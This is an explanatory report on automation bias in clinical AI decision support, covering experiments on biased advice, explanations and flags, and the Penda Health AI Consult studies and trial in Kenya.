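In the main experiment on wording, run online in 2021, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues recruited 438 clinicians from American and Canadian hospitals and 516 non-experts (*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 2022). Each participant read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about men in a mental health emergency. For each call, they chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

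One group had no AI advice. The other four received advice from a language model, which was either unbiased or trained to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Two groups saw this advice as a prescriptive recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The other two saw a descriptive flag, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", or no flag if the model's output was medical help.

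The next table gives the results for clinicians as odds ratios with 95% confidence intervals. An odds ratio above 1 means clinicians were more likely to call the police for that group of men than for the comparison group.

| Advice | Clinicians | African-American men | Muslim men |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 0.84 (0.60 to 1.17) | 0.85 (0.60 to 1.20) |
| Unbiased recommendation | 87 | 0.72 (0.50 to 1.04) | 0.98 (0.67 to 1.44) |
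| Biased recommendation | 90 | 1.54 (1.06 to 2.25) | 1.49 (1.01 to 2.21) |
| Unbiased flag | 80 | 0.99 (0.69 to 1.41) | 1.01 (0.70 to 1.47) |
| Biased flag | 79 | 1.12 (0.76 to 1.65) | 0.79 (0.53 to 1.18) |

Without advice, clinicians treated men alike regardless of race or religion. Biased recommendations made them more likely to call the police for African-American and Muslim men, but biased flags had no significant effect. Clinical training gave little protection, since non-experts showed the same pattern, with odds ratios of 1.55 and 1.72 for biased recommendations and 1.02 and 0.83 for biased flags.

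Participants mostly ignored the biased flags, so their decisions stayed unbiased. Adam and colleagues also estimated how much the model's advice to call the police, or its flag, raised the odds that participants called them.

| Advice | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased recommendation | 2.74 (1.76 to 4.25) | 2.87 (1.95 to 4.21) |
| Biased recommendation | 2.82 (1.81 to 4.40) | 3.82 (2.66 to 5.48) |
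| Unbiased flag | 1.57 (1.04 to 2.38) | 1.18 (0.80 to 1.73) |
| Biased flag | 0.87 (0.57 to 1.33) | 0.99 (0.69 to 1.43) |

When clinicians ignore a flag, they keep their original judgement, even if it is prejudiced. Participants' original judgements were fair in this experiment, but Adam and colleagues can't rule out that a name, accent or photograph might have triggered prejudices that a written description didn't.

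### Do flags also weaken good advice?

Clinicians followed unbiased flags less than unbiased recommendations. If they would call the police for 30% of patients without advice, an unbiased recommendation (odds ratio 2.74) would raise that to 54%, and an unbiased flag (odds ratio 1.57) would raise it to 40%, less than half the increase. The difference between the two odds ratios is probably real but could be chance, with a p-value of about 0.07 by a rough calculation from the confidence intervals. The difference is clear for non-experts, on whom unbiased flags had no significant effect.

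Flags may have helped clinicians be selective, since they followed the unbiased flags (1.57) but not the biased ones (0.87). The same rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.05. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians noticed a problem because the biased model suggested calling the police more often overall. If so, clinicians might not have noticed a model that was wrong just as often but raised the usual number of flags.

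The unbiased model was unbiased in the sense that it was equally likely to suggest the police for each group, but the researchers did not score whether its suggestions, or the participants' decisions, were right. We therefore can't estimate from this experiment how many patients would have gone without the right help because somebody ignored a flag. None of the newer experiments described below repeats the comparison between flags and recommendations, so the case for flags still depends mainly on this one study.

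Whether an alert should recommend an action or only flag a risk probably depends on the action. If a deterioration alert only asks a nurse to repeat a set of vital signs, a needless response takes a few minutes, so a recommendation makes sense. A flag is safer when the wrong action could seriously harm the patient and clinicians already decide well without help.

### Explanations that did not expose a biased model

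Explanations could in principle help clinicians be more selective, because a doctor who sees that a model based its diagnosis on something irrelevant has a reason to reject it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

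The clinicians assessed two patients without AI, then six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a systematically biased model made them for the other three. About half of the clinicians also saw image explanations, which showed the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

| Predictions | Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
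|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard, with explanation | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased, with explanation | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, with a confidence interval from a 7.2-point recovery to a further 2.7-point loss. The flaws they showed were obvious. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that relied on low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice such explanations and stop relying on the model. Without explanations, clinicians lost accuracy mainly by diagnosing diseases the patients didn't have.

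Without explanations, each standard prediction added 2.9 points on average and each biased one subtracted 11.3, so the AI would do more harm than good if more than about one prediction in five (2.9/(2.9 + 11.3)) were biased. With explanations, the break-even point would be about one in three, but the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure that explanations raised it.

Explanations also made little difference to how doctors prescribed. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to each choose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 patients. For each patient, the doctor saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a list of the measurements that had influenced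 it most.

The AI suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour without an explanation and 85 ml an hour with one. It shifted the vasopressor dose by the same amount with or without an explanation. Seeing other doctors' choices shifted the fluid dose by 70 ml an hour, which was not statistically significant. There are no agreed correct doses for these patients, so the experiment could measure how much the advice influenced doctors but not whether it improved their decisions.

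The doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, but their ratings did not predict how closely they followed the explained suggestions. A hospital therefore can't judge an explanation's effect on prescribing from doctors' opinions of it. Some doctors said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues point out that a model is most useful when it finds patterns doctors don't know, which is also when doctors are least likely to find its explanation convincing.

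Newer reviews mostly agree with these two studies. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The additional gain from the explanation was not statistically significant. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong advice.

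Some kinds of explanation may work better than others. The imaging review also covers an experiment in which 118 people each saw one of three kinds, assigned at random. Those who saw counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the AI to change its answer, understood and trusted the AI most. But they were not experts, and trusting the AI more is only useful when it is right.

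### Two small studies of coloured displays

CORONET is an online tool that helps clinicians decide whether to admit cancer patients who have COVID-19. It shows a score from 0 to 3 on a colour bar, and recommends discharge for scores below 1.0 and admission for scores above 1.0. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022) asked 23 professionals to assess ten invented patients. The professionals saw the recommendation, colour bar and score for all ten, and for the last five they also saw a plot of past patients and a chart of the features that had contributed to the score.

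The tool wrongly recommended discharge for one patient in each set. Both needed admission because of their cancer or its treatment, which the model doesn't take into account. Fifteen of the 23 professionals (65%) followed the wrong recommendation when they saw only the colour bar and score, and 11 (48%) followed it when they also saw the explanation. When the tool was right, the professionals chose the correct action about 88% of the time.

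The explanation may have helped, but the two wrong recommendations concerned different patients, whom everybody saw in the same order, so the second mistake may have been easier to spot. After seeing the explanations, 13 of the professionals reported no change in how well they understood when and why the model was wrong, and four said they understood it less well.

The explanation may also have made some clinicians less careful. Decisions that agreed with the tool took a median of 48 seconds with the colour bar and 38 seconds with the explanation. Decisions against the tool took a median of 61 seconds with the colour bar and 84 seconds with the explanation, although that increase could be due to chance. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that explanations reassured people who already agreed with the tool, but practice may also have made them faster.

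We can't tell from the study how many professionals would have discharged these two patients without any advice. This matters because clinicians can make the same mistake as the software without seeing its suggestion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when it was displayed and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was generated but hidden. The difference was not statistically significant. If these estimates are right, about 70% of the errors that looked like overreliance would have happened anyway.

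The other display was a dashboard that used traffic-light colours to show a kidney transplant patient's risk of a serious infection within 90 days and listed the features behind each prediction. *When Performance is not Enough* (Roller, Budde and colleagues, 2022) tested how well eight physicians, four junior and four senior, estimated this risk with and without the dashboard.

| | AUC without dashboard | AUC with dashboard |
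|---|---|---|
| Junior physicians | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Senior physicians | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Model alone | 0.72 | |

The junior physicians improved and the senior physicians did worse, but the study had only eight physicians, who each assessed 15 patients in each part. With about 60 assessments per group in each part, an AUC has a margin of error of roughly ±0.15, so both changes could easily be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues' study of AICare found the opposite, with senior clinicians improving and junior ones getting worse, but it was also too small to settle the question.

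Larger studies suggest that experience gives some protection. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the most experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions best. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, moderately experienced readers graded only 24.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, not much better than the least experienced readers did.

### What can each kind of explanation reveal?

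The woman in the invented ward has a predicted 16% risk of deteriorating. The hospital could add four kinds of information to the display to help her nurse judge whether this prediction is wrong.

| Information | Example | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature list | Breathing rate +7 points, lactate +4, age +2, blood pressure −1 | A mistyped or outdated measurement, or an irrelevant factor | Anything the model was never given |
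| Confidence value | 84% confident that she will stay well | A close call | A confident mistake |
| Uncertainty range | 10% to 25% | Too little data for a precise estimate | Data that don't apply to her |
| Similar patients | 16 of the 100 most similar past patients deteriorated | A comparison group that differs from her in some important way | Differences that nobody recorded |

**Feature lists.** The numbers in the example add up to 12 points, the difference between the ward average of 4% and the woman's 16%. Designers often calculate them as Shapley values, which divide this difference among the features. If the nurse knows that somebody typed a breathing rate of 30 instead of 20, she can see from the list that the mistake inflated the prediction. But the contributions don't measure causal effects, so slowing the woman's breathing would not necessarily lower her risk by 7 points.

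A list is least useful when the model lacks an important fact. CORONET's chart could not list the complications of chemotherapy, so a clinician had to notice that they were missing. In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020) showed feature displays to nurses and doctors in children's intensive care. The clinicians found the displays useful and preferred those that took less effort to read. The study collected opinions in focus groups and did not test whether the clinicians could spot a wrong prediction.

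Clinicians say they want confidence values. In Wysocki and colleagues' study, 22 of the 23 professionals thought it important to know how uncertain a recommendation was. For a risk prediction, however, a confidence value may only repeat the displayed risk, since a 16% risk of deterioration is the same as 84% confidence that the patient will stay well. The value also comes from the same model that may be wrong. A model that has learnt to treat low bone density as a sign of heart failure can predict heart failure with high confidence in a patient with weak bones and a healthy heart.

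Uncertainty ranges help most near a threshold. The woman's range of 10% to 25% lies entirely within yellow, so her colour is fairly secure. A patient at 29% with a range of 22% to 37% could be either yellow or red, so the nurse should give less weight to the colour. A narrow range doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model trained on thousands of patients from another hospital can give precise but wrong estimates at this one.

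A nurse can check information about similar patients against what she knows about her own patient. If most of the 100 similar patients were recovering from planned surgery and her patient came in as an emergency, she has a specific reason to doubt the 16% risk estimate. She can make this comparison only if the display describes the group, and reading the description takes time.

### Eight cues in intensive care

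Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, made the broadest comparison of such information. They first observed six intensive care teams, then asked 25 fellows (doctors in specialist training) to think aloud while planning treatment for four complex patients with sepsis. Each fellow had an AI display for three of the patients and no AI for the fourth. The displays combined eight "reasoning cues", all based on past patients whom a model identified as similar.

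| Cue | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|
| Features typical of similar patients | No influence |
| Unusual features | Four of the five fellows who saw one such cue looked for more evidence |
| Risk score | Moderate scores encouraged some to try a small treatment first and watch the response |
| Difference in risk between plans | Helped fellows choose between plans they were already considering |
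| How often other clinicians chose a plan | Made some fellows doubt an uncommon plan |
| Whether other clinicians agreed on one plan | Agreement swayed some choices, and disagreement reassured fellows that several plans were reasonable |
| Mention of a plan | 12 of 19 fellows considered diuretics for one patient, against 1 of 6 without AI |
| Recommended plan | All six fellows who saw one recommendation to reduce a drug accepted it, though most fellows already favoured that plan |

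Flagging a patient's unusual features seems the most promising way to help clinicians catch mistakes, because it directs their attention to the patient rather than the model's answer. One display flagged a woman's history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluids, but a recent scan had found no such disease. Most of the fellows who saw the flag looked into the contradiction, decided that her heart could tolerate the fluid, and gave more than fellows without AI did.

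We don't know whether that was the better decision, because Sivaraman and colleagues studied how the fellows reasoned and did not measure accuracy. When a recommendation surprised them, some fellows found a medical reason to reject it, but others thought of new reasons to agree with it. Being able to justify a decision is therefore weak evidence that a clinician has checked the advice.

The result for diuretics, which remove excess fluid, also complicates the distinction between flags and recommendations, because it shows that a display can steer clinicians by listing options without recommending any. Just mentioning a plan made fellows more likely to consider it, and nine of the 12 who considered diuretics prescribed them.

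### Asking for the clinician's judgement first

One fellow in that study wanted to look through the patient's data before seeing the AI's description. A hospital could require this by hiding the advice until the clinician has recorded her own view. She could then compare the advice with that view, and she would have to change her mind deliberately to follow wrong advice.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) describes a radiography experiment in which participants interpreted images before and after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 and fell by 9.6. Both losses are smaller than the 11.3 points in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, but the tasks were different. The radiography experiment doesn't show what the same people would have done if they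 had seen the advice first.

Clinicians who decide before seeing advice may reject good advice as well as bad. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) asked examiners for their decisions before and after AI advice on Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In about 8% of cases, correct advice led examiners to replace a wrong diagnosis with the right one, but in 16% they gave a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice. The doctors in MARS-ED also made their plans before seeing the risk score, and they almost never changed them afterwards.

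Asking for a judgement first may therefore have the same drawback as a flag, if it protects clinicians from wrong advice by making them less responsive to all advice. None of these experiments could test this, because none randomised whether clinicians judged the patient before or after seeing the advice while also including both right and wrong advice.

Asking clinicians to record their own judgement before seeing the advice adds less time if they would have assessed the patient anyway. In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, doctors took 83 seconds per patient without advice and 79 with an AI suggestion. Because the suggestion saved so little time, the extra time for similar decisions would mainly be spent recording the first judgement and then reconsidering it.

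Alerts are different because they are meant to spare staff from assessing everyone. At 83 seconds each, assessing all 1,000 patients in the invented ward would take 23 hours, and assessing the 126 with alerts would take almost three. The doctors were reading cases on a computer, so bedside visits would take longer. The hospital could instead tell the nurse which patients to look at but hide each score until she has recorded how worried she is. If recording this took ten seconds per patient, it would add 21 minutes for all 126. Hiding the score would be a poor idea when a patient needs help within moments.

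### Hiding predictions that may be wrong

A hospital could also withhold the predictions most likely to mislead clinicians, an approach called *selective prediction*. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which 259 clinicians diagnosed patients and chose treatments with no AI predictions, all of them, or all but the potentially harmful ones. Withholding those reduced the damage from automation bias overall but increased false negatives.

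*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of automation bias that may explain this result. In a commission error, the clinician follows wrong advice, and in an omission error, she fails to act because the machine didn't prompt her. Withholding a wrong prediction prevents commission errors, but it may cause omission errors if the clinician reads the blank space as reassurance. A label such as "no reliable prediction for this patient" might help, although that needs testing.

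The experiment also favoured selective prediction, because the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. Software in a hospital would not have those diagnoses and would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, so it would sometimes hide a correct prediction or display a wrong one.

### Do clinicians learn that a model is wrong?

Clinicians use the same model many times, so they might learn to distrust it when it keeps making the same mistake. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with physicians who treated a series of fictitious patients. An AI system had wrongly classified each patient as either highly sensitive or barely sensitive to a medicine. The physicians saw the result of each treatment, which gave them the evidence to discover that all the patients were equally sensitive, but they struggled to learn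 this.

Wrong advice from an AI can affect people's decisions even after they stop receiving it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people without medical training to decide whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. The AI was always wrong about one type of sample. In the first experiment, 85 psychology students who saw the AI's advice misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten samples of that type, compared with 0.7 for 84 students without the advice. In a later experiment, people kept making the AI's mistakes after the researchers removed it.

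Even clinicians who distrust a piece of advice may follow it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. By contrast, the 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, cited in the same paper, mostly relied on their own judgement and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. Specialists looking at familiar images may find it easier to check an AI's answer than nurses reading a short description of a patient.

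A hospital that discovers a fault in a model should not wait for staff to notice it. If the model overestimates risk for one group of patients, the hospital can tell staff which patients are affected and that their risk estimates are too high. Staff may need that information even after the hospital has repaired or removed the model.

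## What happened when clinicians received red, yellow and green advice from a language model?

Most of the systems described so far grade a patient's risk. AI Consult, a tool at Penda Health in Kenya, instead uses a large language model to read a clinician's notes during a consultation and comment on her decisions. It marks each comment green, yellow or red. Researchers have tested it with real patients in two large studies.

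Penda runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has trained for about three years and usually works without a doctor in the room.

### How AI Consult works

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool and its first large test. The clinician types into an electronic record with separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medications. When she leaves one of these fields, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

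| Colour | What appears | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Green | A tick | A teenager with a sore throat and a positive strep test has a diagnosis of strep throat |
| Yellow | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore | A woman has vaginal discharge, but the clinician has ordered only a urine test |
| Red | A pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing | A toddler with diarrhoea has a prescription for metronidazole, but no sign of the parasites it treats |

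After acknowledging a red pop-up, the clinician can still leave her decision as it was.

The designers reached this version by trial and error. In an earlier one, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The designers then ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by that point the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. They also tried showing only red alerts, but without a green tick clinicians waited in case a warning was about to appear. The tick also shows that the check has finished, so it is useful here even though it makes sense to leave low-risk patients uncoloured in a ward list.

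### Thresholds written in words

AI Consult's designers wrote the colour thresholds into the prompt, the instructions that the software sends to the model with the record. They could not use a numerical threshold, such as 30%, because AI Consult has no risk score. Each stage of the visit has its own prompt, which describes the clinics, defines the three colours and gives worked examples of each.

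In the prompt for clinical notes, red means an omission or contradiction serious enough to prevent a proper diagnosis, such as no abdominal examination in a patient who may have appendicitis. Yellow means the notes are adequate but would benefit from more detail. The prompt rules out red for missing details of little relevance, such as the sexual history of a patient with a mild sore throat.

Penda needed such instructions because early versions of the tool produced too many alerts. Many red alerts concerned gaps in the patient's history. The requests were not unreasonable, but meeting them all would have required much fuller notes than Penda's clinicians normally write. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) mentions alerts about missing blood pressure readings in children, which Penda does not routinely take. Because of a software fault, acknowledging a red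 pop-up also triggered a new check of whatever the clinician was typing, and the unfinished notes could produce another red pop-up.

Designers can change this kind of threshold by rewriting a sentence, without retraining the model. But they can't calculate how many alerts the new sentence will produce, so they have to test it on records. The prompts also don't specify how many needless red alerts the clinics would accept to prevent one serious mistake.

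Instructions in words can also conflict. In the published prompt for vital signs, one line assigns yellow to a breathing complaint with no recorded breathing rate or oxygen level, and another assigns red. In a worked example, a four-year-old with a cough and difficulty breathing gets red. We can't predict from the prompt which colour a similar child would get.

### Fewer errors in the first study

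From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to about half of the clinicians at 15 clinics, chosen at random within each clinic. For the others, the software ran silently, recording the model's answers without displaying them. Korom and colleagues give the total as 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. (The likely cause is a pair of swapped digits, since OpenAI gives 20,859 visits for the group with AI Consult and the paper gives 20,589.)

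A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results cover visits from 1 March onward, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

| Part of the visit | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
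|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

(The error rates are calculated from the published relative reductions and numbers needed to treat.)

The reduction for tests was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, but the other three reductions were significant. Even with the tool, about half of the treatment plans contained an error by the panel's standard. The panel used a strict standard and counted errors as minor as an antibiotic that was broader than necessary.

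The panel saw only the records, so better notes could look like better care. If a clinician told a mother when to bring her child back but didn't write it down, the panel could count the advice as missing. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. Better notes probably don't explain the whole difference, because the share of visits with an inappropriate medication also fell, from 59.4% to 52.3%, and a prescription records something the clinician did.

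The doctors on the panel often disagreed. When two of them rated the same visit, their scores were within one point in 66% to 78% of cases, depending on the part of the visit. Because the panel didn't know which clinicians had the tool, this disagreement is more likely to have hidden a real difference between visits with and without it than to have created a false one.

AI Consult had no clear benefit for patients. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had answers from fewer than 40% of patients.

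OpenAI made the model, paid for the study, helped to analyse and report it, advised on the tool's development and selected the doctors on the panel. Penda built the tool with the company that supplies its electronic record. All but one of the paper's 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI.

### Did the colours match the errors?

Korom and colleagues also compared the panel's ratings with the last colour the model gave each part of the record, including in visits where the clinician never saw the colour.

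| Final colour | Diagnosis errors | Treatment errors | Errors in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

For diagnosis and treatment, errors were more common with yellow ratings than with green, and most common with red, but for tests the colours were almost uninformative. The panel found an error in a third of the treatment plans rated green, so a clinician who took the green tick as approval would have missed many problems.

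### What coaching changed

At first, clinicians often acknowledged red alerts and changed nothing. Penda tracked this with a measure called "left in red", the share of visits in which the model's last rating of at least one part of the record was red. In the first weeks, this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, although only one group could see the alerts.

Penda then began coaching. Respected colleagues at each clinic showed others how to use the tool, and managers explained why it mattered. Each clinician with the tool received their own left-in-red rate and their rank among peers, much like the emails to oncologists in the Pennsylvania trial. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% in the AI Consult group and stayed at about 40% in the group without it.

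Errors followed a similar pattern. The tool was associated with 4% fewer treatment errors in the first month, a difference that could be due to chance, and 13% fewer after coaching began. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also rewrote prompts and made the software faster during that first month.

The share of visits in which the first check of the record gave at least one red alert also fell from 45% to 35% with AI Consult, but stayed between 45% and 50% without it. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. Clinicians may also have learnt what to write in a note to avoid a red alert. A clinician whose manager tracks her red alerts can clear some of them by adding a line to the record, without changing the patient's care. But first-check red alerts about treatment became less common too, and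 those are harder to prevent with fuller notes alone.

The improvement came with longer visits. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the difference was larger in visits where the software ran more checks.

Penda's safety reports include one death, of an infant who came in during the first month with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The model produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the software did not yet display red alerts reliably or record who had acknowledged them. Penda reviewed 12 safety reports from the study period and found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

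### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. Between April and July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Clinicians received no extra incentive to follow the advice.

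The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical guidance for developing the tool, but had no role in designing or analysing the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool reviewed the reported problems.

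Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjusted estimate corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI Consult, but anything from 13 fewer to one more fits the data.

The trial was large enough to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from advice that clinicians can ignore. It began in the same network four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may have used AI Consult before and kept what they had learnt. That would make the tool look less useful than it was.

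Clinicians with AI Consult again wrote better records. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 records from the trial, and the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, completeness and treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. Specific treatments didn't clearly differ. Clinicians with the tool prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever, compared with 79% for clinicians without it, and there was no clear difference in how many patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment. These groups were small, so the trial could have missed modest changes, but the results are another reason not to equate a better-rated record with better care.

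Both studies used GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better and describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time.

### How can failures be higher and the odds lower?

News coverage of the trial could give readers opposite impressions. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the crude percentages of treatment failures, which were slightly higher with the tool (crude odds ratio 1.08). NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which comes from the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77.

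Both figures can be correct if the two groups treated different mixes of patients. In this invented example, the tool reduces failures at both clinics.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 24 of 2,400 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 56 of 1,600 (3.5%) | 81 of 3,000 (2.7%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 89 of 4,000 (2.2%) |

The overall failure rate is higher with the tool because three quarters of the patients in that group were at clinic B, where failures are common with or without it. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

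The real trial had imbalances of this kind because the researchers randomised clinical officers, not patients. At the Zimmerman clinic, clinicians with AI Consult saw 1,088 of the patients in the analysis and those without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the crude comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjustment also accounts for differences between clinicians, so a few with unusually many failures could have had a similar effect.

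The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but calling it "a 23% decrease" is misleading because the group with AI Consult did not have fewer failures. The 23% estimates how much lower the odds of failure would be with AI Consult for similar patients, and its confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect.

### A thousand red alerts

The six physicians also reviewed 1,000 visits with red alerts. They rated the model's advice, judged how far the clinician had followed it, and decided whether the clinician's choice was justified. This table gives the results from Agweyu and colleagues' flow diagram.

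| Rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| **All advice** | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
| **Clinician's choice judged justified** | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |

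The panel rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of visits, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

Clinicians showed some ability to reject bad advice. They ignored 17 of the 42 alerts with unsafe or inappropriate advice (40%), compared with 206 of the 918 with sound advice (22%). But they fully followed about a fifth of each kind. The percentages for bad advice are imprecise because they are based on only 42 alerts.

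The panel judged the clinician's choice justified in 28.4% of visits. It accepted 92% of choices to follow the advice fully, 15% of choices to follow it partly and 8% of choices to ignore it. Of the 716 choices it faulted, 68% were choices to follow the advice partly.

Partial adherence is easy to criticise because one alert can contain several suggestions. In one example from the first study, a two-year-old's blood test showed anaemia that the clinician had not mentioned. The alert recommended reconsidering the diagnosis, looking for the cause, considering iron studies or questions about diet, and adding anaemia to the treatment plan. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis, but the updated record shows no new tests. The panel could reasonably have called this partial adherence, although the clinician had corrected the main mistake.

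The panel may have judged clinicians largely by whether it thought the advice was sound. Clinicians fully followed sound advice in 180 visits, and the panel judged that fully following the advice was justified in exactly 180 visits. The diagram doesn't show whether these were the same visits, but the match suggests that the panel's physicians first decided whether the advice was sound and then faulted any clinician who departed from it.

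Most of these alerts would count as sound advice in the four-case table used earlier for overrides, unlike most deterioration alerts. But an alert can be "safe and appropriate" without being needed. For example, it can be appropriate to suggest checking a feverish child for a stiff neck even if the child turns out to have a cold. The 91.8% is therefore not a positive predictive value for serious problems.

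A panel can check whether advice agrees with guidelines and with what the clinician wrote, but it can't account for reasons she left out, such as a family that could not afford a test. The physicians on the panel had also read the model's advice before judging her choice, so they may have been susceptible to automation bias themselves.

An unjustified choice does not necessarily harm the patient. Only 102 patients in the whole AI Consult group had a treatment failure within 14 days, so at least 614 of the 716 choices judged unjustified were not followed by one. Some harms, such as the effects of untreated anaemia, would take longer to appear.

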